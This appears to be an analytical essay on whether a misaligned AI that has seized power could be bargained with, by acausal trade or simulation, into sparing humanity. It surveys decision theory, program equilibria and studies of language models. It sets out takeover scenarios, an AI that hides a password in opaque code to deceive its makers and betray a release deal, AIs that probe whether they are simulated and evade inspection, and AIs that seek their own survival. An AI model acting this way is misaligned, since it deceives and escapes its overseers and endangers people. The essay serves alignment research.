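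Some people asked Meacham why anyone should act on their initial beliefs when they now know more. He replied that an agent following the rule does use what it has learned, because its policy can call for different acts in different states of knowledge. But he admits that the rule has counterintuitive results. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, its evidential form recommends taking only the first box, even if the agent can see that the box is empty. A paperclipper that spares its makers in the one-world version acts similarly, because it gives up a planet knowing that it will get nothing in return.

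An updateless paperclipper also needs a starting point from which to judge its policies. *Decision Theory is multifaceted* lists several candidates, including the moment of the decision, the creation of the AI, the earliest event in its data, and the beginning of space-time. The choice can determine whether the makers live, as these illustrative numbers show:

- At the moment of decision, the paperclipper knows it has won, so sparing loses one planet.
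- At the end of its training, it is already misaligned. Suppose there is still a 5% chance that humans catch it, go on to solve alignment and pay. Sparing then gains 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1, or −0.45 planets on average, and it still kills its makers.
- A century before its training, the odds are even, and sparing gains 4.5 planets.

Going back further also makes it unclear which goals the AI should use, since it may not have wanted paperclips early in training. Under Meacham's main rule, it would have to act on the goals it started with. He also describes a variant that uses the agent's present goals and its best guess about its earlier beliefs, which would suit a paperclipper better.

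One commenter on Soares's argument hoped that a fully developed UDT would have the AI reason from a point before it knew which agent it would be. Such an AI might care about its makers because, from that point, it could have turned out to be one of them. The commenter didn't claim this was likely, but it was the most plausible way they could see for UDT to lead to good outcomes for humans. Another commenter objected that an AI that already knows its goals has no incentive to reason as if it didn't.

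### Planets the AI will never see

A decision theory describes how an agent should connect its choices to outcomes, but it doesn't determine which outcomes the agent cares about. The worked case assumes that a paperclip in another world is worth as much to the paperclipper as one on its own planet. An AI could accept UDT or FDT without sharing this preference.

Suppose an AI wants paperclips only in the part of the universe it can reach. The ten planets in the other world are worth nothing to it, so sparing its creators loses one planet under EDT, even in the two-world version. Under UDT, in the one-world version, sparing them loses half a planet on average. The AI doesn't want what the other agents are offering, so its refusal isn't a mistake that a better argument could correct.

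An AI might also value distant paperclips, but less than nearby ones. If it values each distant planet at a fraction *w* of a local one, an offer of ten distant planets for one local planet is large enough only when *w* is above 0.1. Distant agents could compensate for a lower *w* by offering more planets. If *w* is 0.01, they would have to offer more than 100. If *w* is zero, no offer is large enough.

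An AI that wants only to survive, or to keep its reward signal high, is even harder to trade with in the prediction version, because nothing built in another world affects its survival or its reward. Agents in that world could run a copy of the AI and reward the copy, but this would appeal only to an AI that regarded the copy's reward as its own. Matolcsi's hope of getting a particularly good bargain from such AIs therefore depends mostly on the simulation version.

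Training probably wouldn't reveal which kind of AI the makers had built. An AI that wants paperclips everywhere and one that wants them only within reach would run a factory the same way. The makers could ask the AI about its goals, but a misaligned AI might lie or might not yet have formed a view about distant worlds.

### The payer's choice

Each theory also implies whether the humans who solved alignment should give up resources to get the paperclipper to spare the people in its world. Suppose they value those people's lives as much as 100 planets.

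If they reason by causal decision theory, they refuse, because giving up ten planets rescues nobody. If they reason by evidential decision theory in the two-world version, they give up the planets if doing so is good enough evidence that the paperclipper spares its makers. With a perfect link between the two decisions, they gain the equivalent of 90 planets. In the one-world version, they refuse because no paperclipper is in control anywhere, so there is nobody to rescue. Updateless decision theory favours giving up the planets even then, because before the outcome was known, that policy had an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10, or 45 planets.

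In the one-world version, an updateless paperclipper isn't enough for a deal. If the humans would have refused to reward it after winning, a policy of sparing them never gains it anything, so it kills them. Updateless humans, in turn, wouldn't reward a paperclipper that would have killed people anyway. In the two-world version, a deal works if both sides use EDT and each side's choice is good evidence about the other's.

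Humans might also hand over what they promised because they had promised it, whatever their decision theory, but a paperclipper values promises only as a means to more paperclips.

One commenter thought that people today couldn't bind their later selves to Matolcsi's scheme. Someone asked why, in that case, the commenter's later self would follow UDT once it had nothing left to gain. The commenter answered that it would do so only if it still thought UDT was right, not because of any earlier commitment. The commenter no longer fully endorsed UDT, but still preferred it to any other specific approach they knew. They were even more opposed to building it into AIs, which might then use it forever.

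### Whether a CDT agent would rewrite itself

A CDT agent that can edit its own code has good reason to stop using CDT in some situations. Suppose a predictor will scan it tomorrow and then fill the boxes for Newcomb's problem. If the agent rewrites itself today to take only the closed box, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 there. It gives up the $1,000 in the other box, so it comes out $999,000 ahead. One might therefore expect any AI smart enough to edit itself to end up cooperating with predictors.

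But rewriting its own code helps a CDT agent only with predictions it can still influence. Meacham gives the example of a predictor who decides what to put in the boxes before the agent is born. Even if this agent can bind itself, it takes both boxes, because nothing it does can cause a different prediction. Agents in another world who would reward the AI for sparing its creators are like that predictor. They never receive a signal from the AI, so a CDT agent has no reason to edit its code to earn their reward.

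Causal decision theory (CDT) can favor a commitment to spare humans if the Everett branches split after the AI makes it. Suppose an AI is still in a laboratory on Monday, and a quantum event on Tuesday decides whether it escapes. On Monday, the AI rewrites itself so that it will spare its makers if it escapes. In the branch where it fails, humans stop it, find the commitment in its code, and later solve alignment. The rewrite then causes them to reward the AI. If the reward is ten planets, sparing humans means giving up one, and the odds of escape are even, the AI gains 4.5 planets on average, so a CDT agent should make the commitment.

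This exception is narrow. The AI has to think of the deal and bind itself before it knows whether it will win, when its makers might still notice the change. Binding itself after it has won can't cause anyone to keep their side of the deal. The AI must also assign at least a one-in-eleven chance to humans stopping it, solving alignment and keeping their side, and an AI that was close to taking over might put the chance much lower.

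An EDT agent may also want to change how it reasons. Meacham describes an example by Arntzenius in which an agent bets on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on them wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. Either way, the Red Sox look better to an EDT agent, because they offer the bigger win or the smaller loss. It therefore always bets on them and expects to lose $7 over the ten games. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and expects to gain $7.

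An EDT agent that could bind itself before hearing any predictions would commit to betting on the Yankees. Similarly, an EDT paperclipper that thought about the one-world version early enough would commit to sparing its makers. If it thinks about this only after it has won, it has no reason to start reasoning updatelessly about an event whose outcome it already knows. One commenter on Soares's argument thought it obvious that agents should commit to something like UDT from now on if they can, but not at all obvious that they should apply it to what they had already learned.

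Matolcsi thought there was a decent chance that the first AI to take over would use something like causal decision theory (CDT), which he considered very common among humans. Another commenter disagreed, citing how people naturally respond to threats. If that AI does use something like CDT, only the simulation version could work on it.

### What language models do

Today's language models are far from superintelligent, but researchers can test how they reason about problems like these. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, with scores from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten answers at each level.

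When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When it did, six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, including 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its answers at 80% similarity, but never at higher levels. GPT-4o gave mixed answers throughout, and its cooperation rose only slowly as similarity increased.

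The researchers also used another language model to classify the players' written reasoning. Most of it was about getting the best result for the player itself, and little of it showed concern for the players' combined welfare. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. This suggests that the models cooperated because they expected to gain from it, as an EDT agent would, and not out of general kindness. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't affect, which is how a CDT agent reasons.

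Models that reasoned more like EDT agents usually took the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that otherwise the other player would defect. With the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player), cooperating is then worthwhile if the score is above 1/3. In a few cases, a model assumed instead that the other player would otherwise make the opposite choice, which raises the threshold to 5/7, the same as for near-copies. Two models with the same decision theory can therefore behave differently because they interpret the score differently.

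Some of the results don't fit any consistent decision theory. Three models cooperated to some extent when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but listed it as unavailable. Some cooperated much less when the prompt described differences between the players instead of similarities. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores that represented only random noise.

The models also tended to rate themselves as highly similar to other models after reading those models' reasoning. An AI with this tendency might overestimate how closely its choice was linked to that of a distant agent offering a reward, and so spare its makers on weak grounds. A superintelligence would presumably correct this error. It would also have less reason to think it resembled such agents, which want different things and may reason quite differently.

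In its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found that more capable models tended to view EDT more favourably. Kundu and colleagues credit Oesterheld and others with first establishing this trend. If it continues, a superintelligence would be less likely to reject the two-world version of the deal on the grounds that it can't cause what it would get in return.

The trend is weaker evidence about the one-world version. The test Anthropic used compares EDT with CDT, and FDT gives the same answer as EDT on nearly all of its questions, so a model moving towards FDT would look much like one moving towards EDT. Only a few questions, such as those based on counterfactual mugging and Parfit's hitchhiker, separate updateless agents from the rest. The test's developers tentatively plan to add more such questions so they can measure updatelessness separately.

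## Whether distant agents can predict the AI's policy

A reward from distant agents gives an AI a reason to spare its makers only if the reward depends on what the AI does. Sensitivity measures this dependence. It is the probability that the AI is rewarded if it spares its makers minus the probability that it is rewarded if it kills them. The strength of the AI's incentive is the value of the offered reward multiplied by sensitivity.

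If the distant agents offer ten planets for each one the AI gives up, and their worlds have the same measure as the AI-ruled worlds, their sensitivity must exceed 0.1. If their worlds have a measure of 0.1 and the AI-ruled worlds 0.9, it must exceed 0.9. Agents who reward 95% of the AIs that spare their creators and 20% of those that don't have a sensitivity of 0.75, which is more than enough in the first case but too little in the second.

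Payers who give more can rely on less accurate predictions. In the table, the measures stay at 0.1 and 0.9, and payers give one ten-millionth of what they own, which Matolcsi thought they could raise quite easily.

| What sparing costs the AI | Sensitivity needed |
|---|---|
| One star system | 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| A month's delay, no aliens | 0.0015 |
| A year's delay, no aliens | 0.018 |
| A year's delay, with aliens (Matolcsi's upper figure) | 0.9 |

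If the AI would lose only a star system by sparing its creators, almost any real dependence of distant agents' predictions on its policy is enough to give it a reason to spare them. But losing a year in a race against aliens would be a much larger sacrifice, and the agents would have to predict its policy almost perfectly to make that worthwhile.

### Running, proving and comparing

Distant agents could make a reward depend on what the AI does in three ways. The most direct is to run the AI's code on a description of what it observes once its makers are helpless, and give the reward if it spares them. The agents don't have to understand the code, but they do have to get both the code and the observations right, because the AI's choice may depend on a small detail of either. They also have to run the code for long enough to see whether the AI changes its mind. An AI that notices it is a copy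 may also behave differently from the original.

Distant agents could instead try to prove what the AI does. They would define in a formal language what counts as sparing its makers, search for a proof that the AI's code meets that definition, and reward the AI if they find one. A proof can cover a billion years of behaviour without anyone running the program for that long. If the logic is sound and the definition captures what the agents meant, they never reward an AI that kills its makers. Sensitivity is then the chance that they find a proof when the AI does spare its makers. That chance may be small. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving things about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. It is also hard to define "alive and free" in a formal language.

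Payers who rely on similarity don't need the AI's code. They use evidence that the AI makes decisions as they do, as in Oesterheld's argument for cooperation between agents who reason alike. They then treat their own choice to keep the deal as evidence that the AI keeps it too. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the two reason so similarly that both keep the deal or both break it, and that otherwise their choices are unrelated. The AI's decision to spare its makers then raises the probability of payment by 0.3, however often the payers pay in the unrelated cases. This increase is enough to make the ten-for-one offer worth accepting with equal measures, but not with measures of 0.1 and 0.9.

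This method is weak because the resemblance may be superficial. A paperclipper and a human civilization have different goals and origins, so 30% could be far too high. A commenter on Critch's essay about norms similarly said that, without simulations, an agent can cooperate only with agents whose decisions are already linked to its own, and expected these to be fairly few.

### Two programs that check each other

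If distant agents predict the AI by simulating it, and the AI predicts them the same way, neither side ever reaches a decision. The agents' simulated AI must predict whether they will reward it for sparing its creators, so it simulates them, and those simulated agents simulate the AI again, and so on.

Game theorists study this problem using games in which each player submits a program that can read the other programs' code before it acts. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots written even slightly differently therefore defect on each other. CliqueBot can't help a paperclipper cooperate with the distant agents that would reward it for sparing its creators, because their programs will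 never match.

Oesterheld proposed a more robust program in 2019, called the ε-grounded FairBot. In the deal between the AI and its payers, each side would follow two steps:

1. With a small probability ε, keep your side of the deal without checking anything.
2. Otherwise, run the other side's program, and keep the deal only if it does.

Suppose ε is 0.1. Each program then has a one-in-ten chance of keeping the deal without checking, and otherwise it runs the other side's program. The resulting chain contains ten programs on average and has about a half-percent chance of going beyond 50. The last program keeps the deal, so the one that ran it does too, and so on back to the first. The AI therefore spares its makers and the payers pay.

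If the AI always kills its makers, these payers still pay it a tenth of the time because of the first step, so their sensitivity is 1 − ε, or 0.9. With measures of 0.1 and 0.9 and an offer of ten planets for one, a sensitivity of 0.9 only lets the AI break even, so the payers would need a smaller ε. An ε of 0.01 raises their sensitivity to 0.99, but the average chain then contains 100 programs.

The program works less well when there are more than two parties. As Cooper and colleagues explain, if each program has to run two others, every run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 0.1, this is 1.8, so the tenth level has more than 350 runs on average. A program could instead run only one party, chosen at random. But if that party breaks the deal, the program can't distinguish between an untrustworthy party and one that is punishing someone else for breaking it.

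Their solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. It is unclear where agents in worlds that can't signal each other would get such a sequence. Without one, the programs can't reach some of the outcomes they could reach with it. Programs without a shared sequence do much better in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players. A paperclipper that values every planet equally and collects planets from several worlds is playing roughly this kind of game.

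### Cooperation by proof

A proof-based FairBot searches through proofs up to a certain length and cooperates if it finds one showing that the other program cooperates. Otherwise it defects. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that two of these programs cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs. This might seem surprising, since each program's choice depends on the other's, and one might expect both to fail to find a proof and defect.

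This result comes from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Take the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. Anyone who reads their code can prove this. By Löb's theorem, there is then a proof that both cooperate, and both programs find it.

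Critch prefers a simpler result called Payor's lemma. Let *x* mean that everyone keeps the deal, and let □*x* mean that there is a proof of *x*. Suppose each party keeps the deal if it can prove that □*x* implies *x*, or in other words that a proof of everyone's cooperation would be enough to bring it about. It follows in six lines that everyone keeps the deal:

1. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. This is the rule that the parties follow.
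2. *x* → (□*x* → *x*). This holds for any statement.
3. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*). By line 2, a proof of *x* can be turned into a proof of □*x* → *x*.
4. □*x* → *x*. This follows from lines 3 and 1.
5. □(□*x* → *x*). Lines 1 to 4 are a proof of line 4.
6. *x*. This follows from lines 5 and 1.

No agent has to go first, and none runs another's program. Critch considers this much more efficient than nested simulations, which can continue until they run out of memory.

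The two sides don't need to use the same method. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that an ε-grounded FairBot and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, and that neither player could gain by switching programs.

These results remove the regress, but they assume that each side has the other's code. They also don't determine the terms of a trade. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that program equilibria can produce almost any outcome in which each player does at least as well as it could if the others tried to minimize its payoff. One pair of programs might therefore exchange Earth for two planets, and another pair might exchange it for 200. If the AI's program requires at least 20 planets and the distant agents' program offers ten, they won't trade.

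### Humans who inspect an AI

An example from Soares shows how hard it is to make a decision depend on what an AI will do. Humans agree to let a paperclip-maximising AI out of a box in return for half the universe. They understand most of its code and give it a 50% chance of keeping the deal, so they expect a quarter of the universe on average, which seems better than what they would get from the next AI. But they can't recognise a traitor and would have given one the same 50%. Betraying them therefore doesn't make the AI's release any less likely, and it doubles the number of paperclips.

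Soares accepts that humans would probably approve aligned AIs more often than misaligned ones, but thinks this is the wrong comparison. Suppose they approve 60% of aligned AIs and 40% of paperclippers. If they would approve 40% of paperclippers whether or not those paperclippers later honored the deal, a paperclipper gains nothing by honoring it. Its code is fixed, and it has a reason to honor the deal only if the humans would have decided differently about that code had it led to betrayal.

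A paperclipper that can redesign its own mind has some reason to make itself easy for humans to understand, since they might otherwise refuse to release it. But it gets more paperclips if it only looks easy to understand. Soares imagines it adding a few opaque components to a mind that already has plenty of parts humans can't follow. The humans think the mind mostly makes sense, so they release it. An alien superintelligence examines the same components and finds that the AI cooperates only with agents who can read a hidden password. The humans can't read it, so the AI can betray them and still trade with the alien.

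These components might deter potential partners who can only just follow the AI's code. Soares doesn't know how much of its mind an AI would hide once it took this into account. But he thinks that if many young species release AIs they don't understand, an AI could gain a lot from being able to exploit them.

Humans might hope to get at least one star system, which is about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe. Being released is worth the whole reachable universe to the paperclipper, so giving humans a star system makes sense if there is more than a 10⁻²⁴ chance that its release depended on doing so. Soares thinks a superintelligence could become confident that the chance was lower. This takes about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses (he says about 75), and the AI could collect it by scanning the humans' brains and confirming that they never looked in the right place. He grants that humans might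 have had a better chance than 10⁻²⁴ of finding the password, but their success or failure would leave traces the AI could check.

No mind could easily be that sure of anything, since its records might be corrupted or its reasoning mistaken. But this doubt helps humans only if the possible error makes a reward for sparing them more likely than a reward for betraying them, because sensitivity is the difference between those two probabilities.

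Soares also thinks that people who understood an AI well enough to verify its promise wouldn't need the deal, because they could probably build an aligned AI instead.

### Payers who can read the password

The agents in other worlds who offer the AI planets have a superintelligence of their own, so a password that fools humans wouldn't fool them. An AI that wants those planets has a good reason to make its policy easy for them to understand, and it gains nothing by hiding a plan that they will find.

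The AI also can't examine distant agents as it could examine its makers. By scanning brains on Earth, it can learn that those people missed the password, but it can't learn what a superintelligence in another branch noticed. Given the rewards in the table, an AI that refuses to give up one star system has to believe that the distant agents' sensitivity is below 9 × 10⁻¹⁷. It might find a general argument that they can't track it at all, but it can't become that confident by checking what they looked at.

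However, the distant agents face Soares's question of whether they would have acted differently if this particular AI had been a traitor. The humans in his example have the AI's code but can't read it, whereas the distant agents can read any code they have but, because they live in another world, have to work out which code to read.

If the AI has committed itself to sparing its creators, the distant agents who would reward it for doing so also have to confirm that the commitment binds its whole mind and that no part of the AI will overwrite it later.

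### AIs that really exist

Soares worried that distant agents would spend nearly everything on plausible AIs that never existed. He compared real histories to thin, wiggly curves drawn on a disk. Picking a random point on the disk is easy, but picking only points that lie on a curve is hard.

In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares measured the problem in bits of entropy. If the payers' guesses are spread 50 bits too widely, only about one payment in 10¹⁵ reaches an AI that exists. If it is also true that only one branch in a billion succeeds, everything the successful branches own is worth about 10⁻²⁴ of a universe to each failed branch, or roughly one star system. Soares guessed that the excess would be at least 50 bits and thought it could easily be 1,000, which would make the payments practically worthless.

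Matolcsi replied that the AI has the same difficulty. He supposed that alignment succeeds in half of all branches and that each successful civilization simulates two misaligned AIs. An AI that knows only this should think it is twice as likely to be in a simulation as in the real world. It then learns many details about its world, such as the strength of gravity and the name of the person who built it. If it can't tell which details are typical of real histories, it should find them as surprising in a simulation as in the real world, so the odds remain two to one.

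Another commenter thought that distant civilizations' mistakes would cancel out. A civilization that tries to model our AI and gets it wrong may accurately model some other civilization's AI instead, while a third civilization may model ours by mistake. But the mistakes cancel out only if the mistaken models match AIs that exist somewhere, which Soares doubted.

Soares eventually dropped this doubt because the agents offering the deal could use a real misaligned AI that was about to arise near them. Even a very spread-out sample would work if the simulations were convincing and no AI could predict how the sample was skewed. If all the AIs accepted the deal, they would control more resources overall, so each could expect to gain.

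One commenter still thought the original argument was right and gave the example of a Solomonoff inductor, an idealised reasoner that considers every computable explanation of its observations and favours the shortest. If most of the histories that distant agents might simulate never happened, this reasoner should expect a typical simulation to differ from any real history. If it then finds that its surroundings match a real history, and no distant agent has simulated that exact history, it will correctly conclude that it is not in a simulation.

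The commenter acknowledged that this reasoner can distinguish a very good simulation from a perfect one, which no AI with limited computing power could do. They weren't sure how far the argument applied to real AIs and were open to correction. Soares agreed that entropy probably makes it hard to fool a superintelligence in this way, and that simulators who can't fool it have much less to bargain with. But he thought the point was basically moot, because distant agents could still use real AIs built by aliens near them.

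This answer works better for the simulation version than for the prediction version. In the prediction version, the distant agents don't need to fool anyone, but some of the AIs they study must share the real AI's goals, or the reward is worthless to it. Those AIs must also make decisions the same way the real AI does, or the reward doesn't depend on what the real AI does. Agents who study an alien paperclipper may make a lot of paperclips without learning much about how the paperclipper on Earth treats humans.

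Suppose the payers fund the AI's goals half as often as they should, and that studying similar AIs gives them a sensitivity of one half. If the payers and the AI have equal measure, the offer of ten planets is worth 10 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 planets, and the AI should give up one planet for it. If the payers' measure is 0.1 and the AI's is 0.9, the offer is worth only about 0.28 planets, and the AI should refuse. Waiting for an alien AI helps the payers find goals that actually occur, but it raises their sensitivity only if misaligned AIs from different worlds tend to reason alike.

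### The AI's early choices

The AI also has to predict whether the distant agents exist, what they want and whether they will reward it for sparing people. A mature superintelligence could take as long as it liked to work this out. But the AI sacrifices the most by sparing people during the takeover and immediately afterwards, when it may still be quite bad at such predictions.

A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* thought that the deal could fail because the AI can't yet predict the distant agents when it makes its early choices. If those agents know that its choices don't depend on what they will do, they have no reason to reward it for sparing its creators. An AI that realises this has no reason to spare anyone.

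For example, suppose the payers value the lives of everyone on Earth as much as 100 planets, and the two groups of worlds have equal measure. The payers predict the AI perfectly and give it ten planets if it spares its makers. A young AI would spare them 30% of the time anyway, and the prospect of payment raises this to 35%. The payers then give up an average of 3.5 planets per AI-ruled world and save one additional Earth for every 20 such worlds. That is 70 planets for each Earth saved, which is worthwhile to them because they value an Earth at 100. But if the prospect of payment raises the figure only to 32%, they give up 160 planets for each Earth saved, which is more than it is worth to them.

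One commenter suggested that the AI could leave people alive until it could predict the distant agents offering the deal well, then kill people if the deal turned out to be worthless. Another replied that most of the sacrifice comes before the AI is really smart. Waiting would keep the AI from giving up the Earth's sunlight for nothing, but it wouldn't prevent the delay to its early expansion. The AI therefore has to make the harder decision first, since in the table, accepting a year's delay in a race with aliens requires a sensitivity of 0.9, whereas giving up a star system later requires almost none.

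A young AI trained on human writing would at least have a good idea of what humans offering it a deal would want. But others may have more to offer. One commenter imagined that ancient relatives of crocodiles had a 20% chance of giving rise to a civilization that aligned its AI, while humans did so in only 0.01% of worlds. The crocodiles' successors would then control far more than ours. An AI that considered this early on might commit itself to finding out what the most powerful group offering deals wanted, and that group might not care about humans. Matolcsi doubted that other species' successors would take as much interest in Earth, because their ancestors never feared losing to us or wished for a deal like this one.

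### What a commitment could change

The commenter who raised the problem of early choices thought that a binding commitment by humanity might solve it, if people specified the commitment well enough. Agents bound to reward any AI that spares its makers will do so even if they know that the AI couldn't predict them when it made its choice. The AI then only has to estimate how likely civilizations like its makers' are to bind themselves in this way, which is easier than working out how a superintelligence in another world will reason about the deal. It can find some evidence of this in what its makers wrote and did.

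A commitment can also specify terms that the AI would otherwise have to guess, such as how much the payers deduct for deaths and how soon the AI must bind itself. The same commenter thought people could help the AI predict them just by making their likely payment policy clear.

A commitment made on Earth doesn't bind anyone in another branch. To an AI that takes over here, it is only evidence that people elsewhere made a similar commitment and will keep it. The commenter who proposed the commitment noted that people here would survive only if other branches or aliens had made one too. Nobody has shown how people today could bind their much more powerful later selves, even in a branch where alignment succeeds.

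Committing to reward AIs that spare their creators also doesn't make distant agents any better at predicting the AI. They still have to find AIs that really exist and tell which of them do this. If they can't, they may reward the wrong AIs.

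## What changes if the AI may be in a simulation

Agents in other worlds who would reward the AI for sparing people can run copies of its situation as well as predict what it will do. An AI that knows this can't be sure that it is the original. That uncertainty makes little difference to an AI that already accepts acausal trade, but it can give an AI that ignores offers from other worlds a reason to spare people.

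### How a copy earns its own reward

A paperclipper that reasons by causal decision theory (CDT) turns down ten planets in another world because nothing it does can affect whether it gets them. If it is a simulated copy, however, the agents offering them are watching it, and they give it ten planets when they see it spare the people around it. Its choice then causes the reward in the ordinary way.

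If the paperclipper spares people, it gains ten planets if it is a copy and loses one if it is the original. It should therefore spare them when *s*, the probability that it is a copy, is above 1/11, the same threshold as under Matolcsi's terms. When *s* is one half, sparing people gains it 4.5 planets on average, and when *s* is 5%, it loses 0.45. The threshold is higher if the original has to sacrifice more. If the delay from sparing people made the original lose a thousand planets and the reward were still ten, *s* would have to be above 99%.

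The value of *s* depends on how often humans succeed and how many copies they run. Suppose humans solve alignment in a fraction *p* of worlds and run *n* copies in each of those worlds, and the AI thinks it is equally likely to be any copy or original. Sparing people is then worthwhile when 10*pn* is greater than 1 − *p*. If humans succeed in half of worlds, one copy in each successful world is enough. If they succeed in one world in a thousand, they have to run 100 copies in each successful world and set aside a thousand planets there to reward them.

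Each successful world offers 10*n* planets in total, so the condition is the same as for a single offer of 10*n* planets in the prediction version. Running copies doesn't reduce the number of planets these worlds must offer, but it lets them influence an AI that considers only the effects it causes.

A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* suggested that humans who succeed at alignment ask their aligned AI what their chances had been, and run more copies the luckier they had been. A misaligned AI would then find it about equally likely that it was a copy whether alignment was easy or hard. But if humans succeeded in only one in a billion worlds, each successful world would have to run about 100 million copies of the takeover.

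### Which AIs respond to the number of copies

As Soares argued, the number of copies makes no difference to an updateless paperclipper with linear values, which considers only how many planets its policy gains and loses in total.

His example of one surviving branch in a billion shows that running many copies doesn't guarantee a large reward. If the survivors run a trillion copies, there are a thousand copies for every original, and an AI that counts them is 99.9% sure that it is a copy. But suppose the survivors can offer only half a billion planets in total. Weighted by measure, that is half a planet for each planet an AI gives up, so the updateless paperclipper refuses. A CDT paperclipper with linear values also refuses, because each copy would get only a two-thousandth of a planet.

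The number of simulated copies matters much more to an AI that is easily satisfied. If it wants only to survive, giving up a planet in the real world hardly affects it, but it would lose everything it wants if it were a copy and the simulators switched it off. Even a small chance of being a copy could therefore persuade it to spare humans. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers AIs that seek things like reward or continued deployment, and warns that many take so few resources to satisfy that adversaries could easily pull them away from their developers. Incentives from distant agents might work on them too. That would help agents who want humans spared, but also any others who want something from the AI.

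Some AIs might ignore the possibility that they are in a simulation. Matolcsi imagines one that refuses to give up a tangible planet for the sake of simulators it has never seen. He guesses that such an AI wouldn't manage the complicated plot needed to take over. But he admits that some very shrewd political operators would never take such an argument seriously, and an AI could be like them.

### Recognising the real world

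Soares thinks a superintelligence would know when it had reached the real world. He discusses a plan to train a young paperclipper in increasingly complex games, so that it never knows whether it has left them. He expects the plan to fail for several reasons.

- The real world contains far more computing power than any simulation that humans could run.
- It is the first world with a convincing account of how the AI came to exist, in which the AI's own computers are continuous with everything around them.
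- Some of its contents are hard to fake. To show how a global stock market reacts to a superintelligence's trades, the simulators might have to run a lot of human brains.
- The AI can set problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding the factors of certain large numbers. If it gets correct answers, someone must have the computing power to find them.

These are good reasons to think that people today couldn't fool a superintelligence, and Matolcsi agrees that they couldn't. But his simulators would own a large part of a universe and have their own superintelligence. They could factor the number themselves and pass on the answer, so a correct answer would show only that a powerful computer exists somewhere, not that it exists in the AI's world. The AI also can't know what kinds of computation are possible outside the simulation, where even the physics might be different.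 If the simulators resorted to a real planet under a false sky, the AI would have no simulated physics to find flaws in.

Matolcsi would also let the simulators interfere with the AI's senses and even its thinking. Soares replied that the trade would come under a lot of strain if the simulators had to intercept the AI's internal checks.

Another commenter thought the real world was a simpler explanation of an AI's observations than a simulation, because the simulation explanation has to describe a universe, find a civilization in it that runs simulations, and then pick out the right simulation. Matolcsi answered that the ordinary explanation also has to pick out a planet, a time and a place, and that specifying a planet with a server on it takes no longer a description than specifying Earth. Soares still thought the simulation needed a longer description, because the simulators could have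 run so many others instead. This was part of his worry about sampling real AIs, which he later dropped.

### Committing before checking

Even if a mature superintelligence could tell that it was in the real world, a young one might not be able to yet. Matolcsi's terms rely on this by requiring the AI to commit itself before it tries to find out whether it is in a simulation.

Suppose the AI thinks there is an even chance that it is a simulated copy, and it has a perfect test for whether it is. If it could run the test in secret, it would spare people only if it was a copy, which would save it a planet in the real world, or half a planet on average. But if it is a copy and the simulators catch it testing, it loses ten planets. If they catch it with probability *d*, the average loss is 5*d* planets, so the test is worth running only if *d* is below 0.1. Simulators who can inspect the AI's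 memory would probably catch it more often than that.

A different commenter applied the same reasoning to evidence about humans. Alignment might be so hard that humans never solve it, in which case there are no human simulators. But the AI can't know this without evidence about things like how intelligent humans are, and to pass the test it has to commit before gathering that evidence. Someone replied that superintelligences can take as long as they like to work out an acausal trade. That is true when they only predict each other, but here the simulators have set a deadline.

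The deadline is less useful if the AI already has the evidence when it takes over. An AI trained on human writing starts out knowing a lot about how capable humans are and how their alignment research went. It may have formed a view of their chances before it had any reason to think about simulators.

### AIs that run their own copies

A commenter pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations too, filling its universe with copies of its own early life, and that if it usually wins, it would have far more resources for this than humans.

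Suppose humans win in one world in a thousand and run a million copies of the young AI each time they win. There are then about a thousand human-run copies for every original, so a young AI that thinks it is equally likely to be any copy or original is 99.9% sure that humans are running it. If each victorious AI also runs 100,000 copies, that figure drops to about 1%. The AIs run only a tenth as many copies per world as the humans do, but they win 999 worlds for every one that humans win.

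Lowering this probability doesn't by itself change the young AI's best choice. If its choice makes no difference in an AI-run copy, it can ignore that possibility and compare the other two. There are still about a thousand copies that could earn ten planets for every original that could lose one. The decision changes only if the AIs running copies reward killing. In this example, a reward of a little over a tenth of a planet per copy would be enough.

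But a paperclipper can't really offer itself this reward. It would have filled those planets with paperclips anyway, so giving the planets to a ruthless copy doesn't add any paperclips. A copy that cared about the total number of paperclips would realise this and ignore the offer.

The strategy is better suited to an AI that wants to survive. Matolcsi accepts that such an AI might conquer the universe, run many simulations of its younger self, and give all of them eternal life. He doesn't know how to reason about this. One difficulty is that an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) has little reason to carry out the plan after it has won, because its younger self has already made the decision that the copies were supposed to influence.

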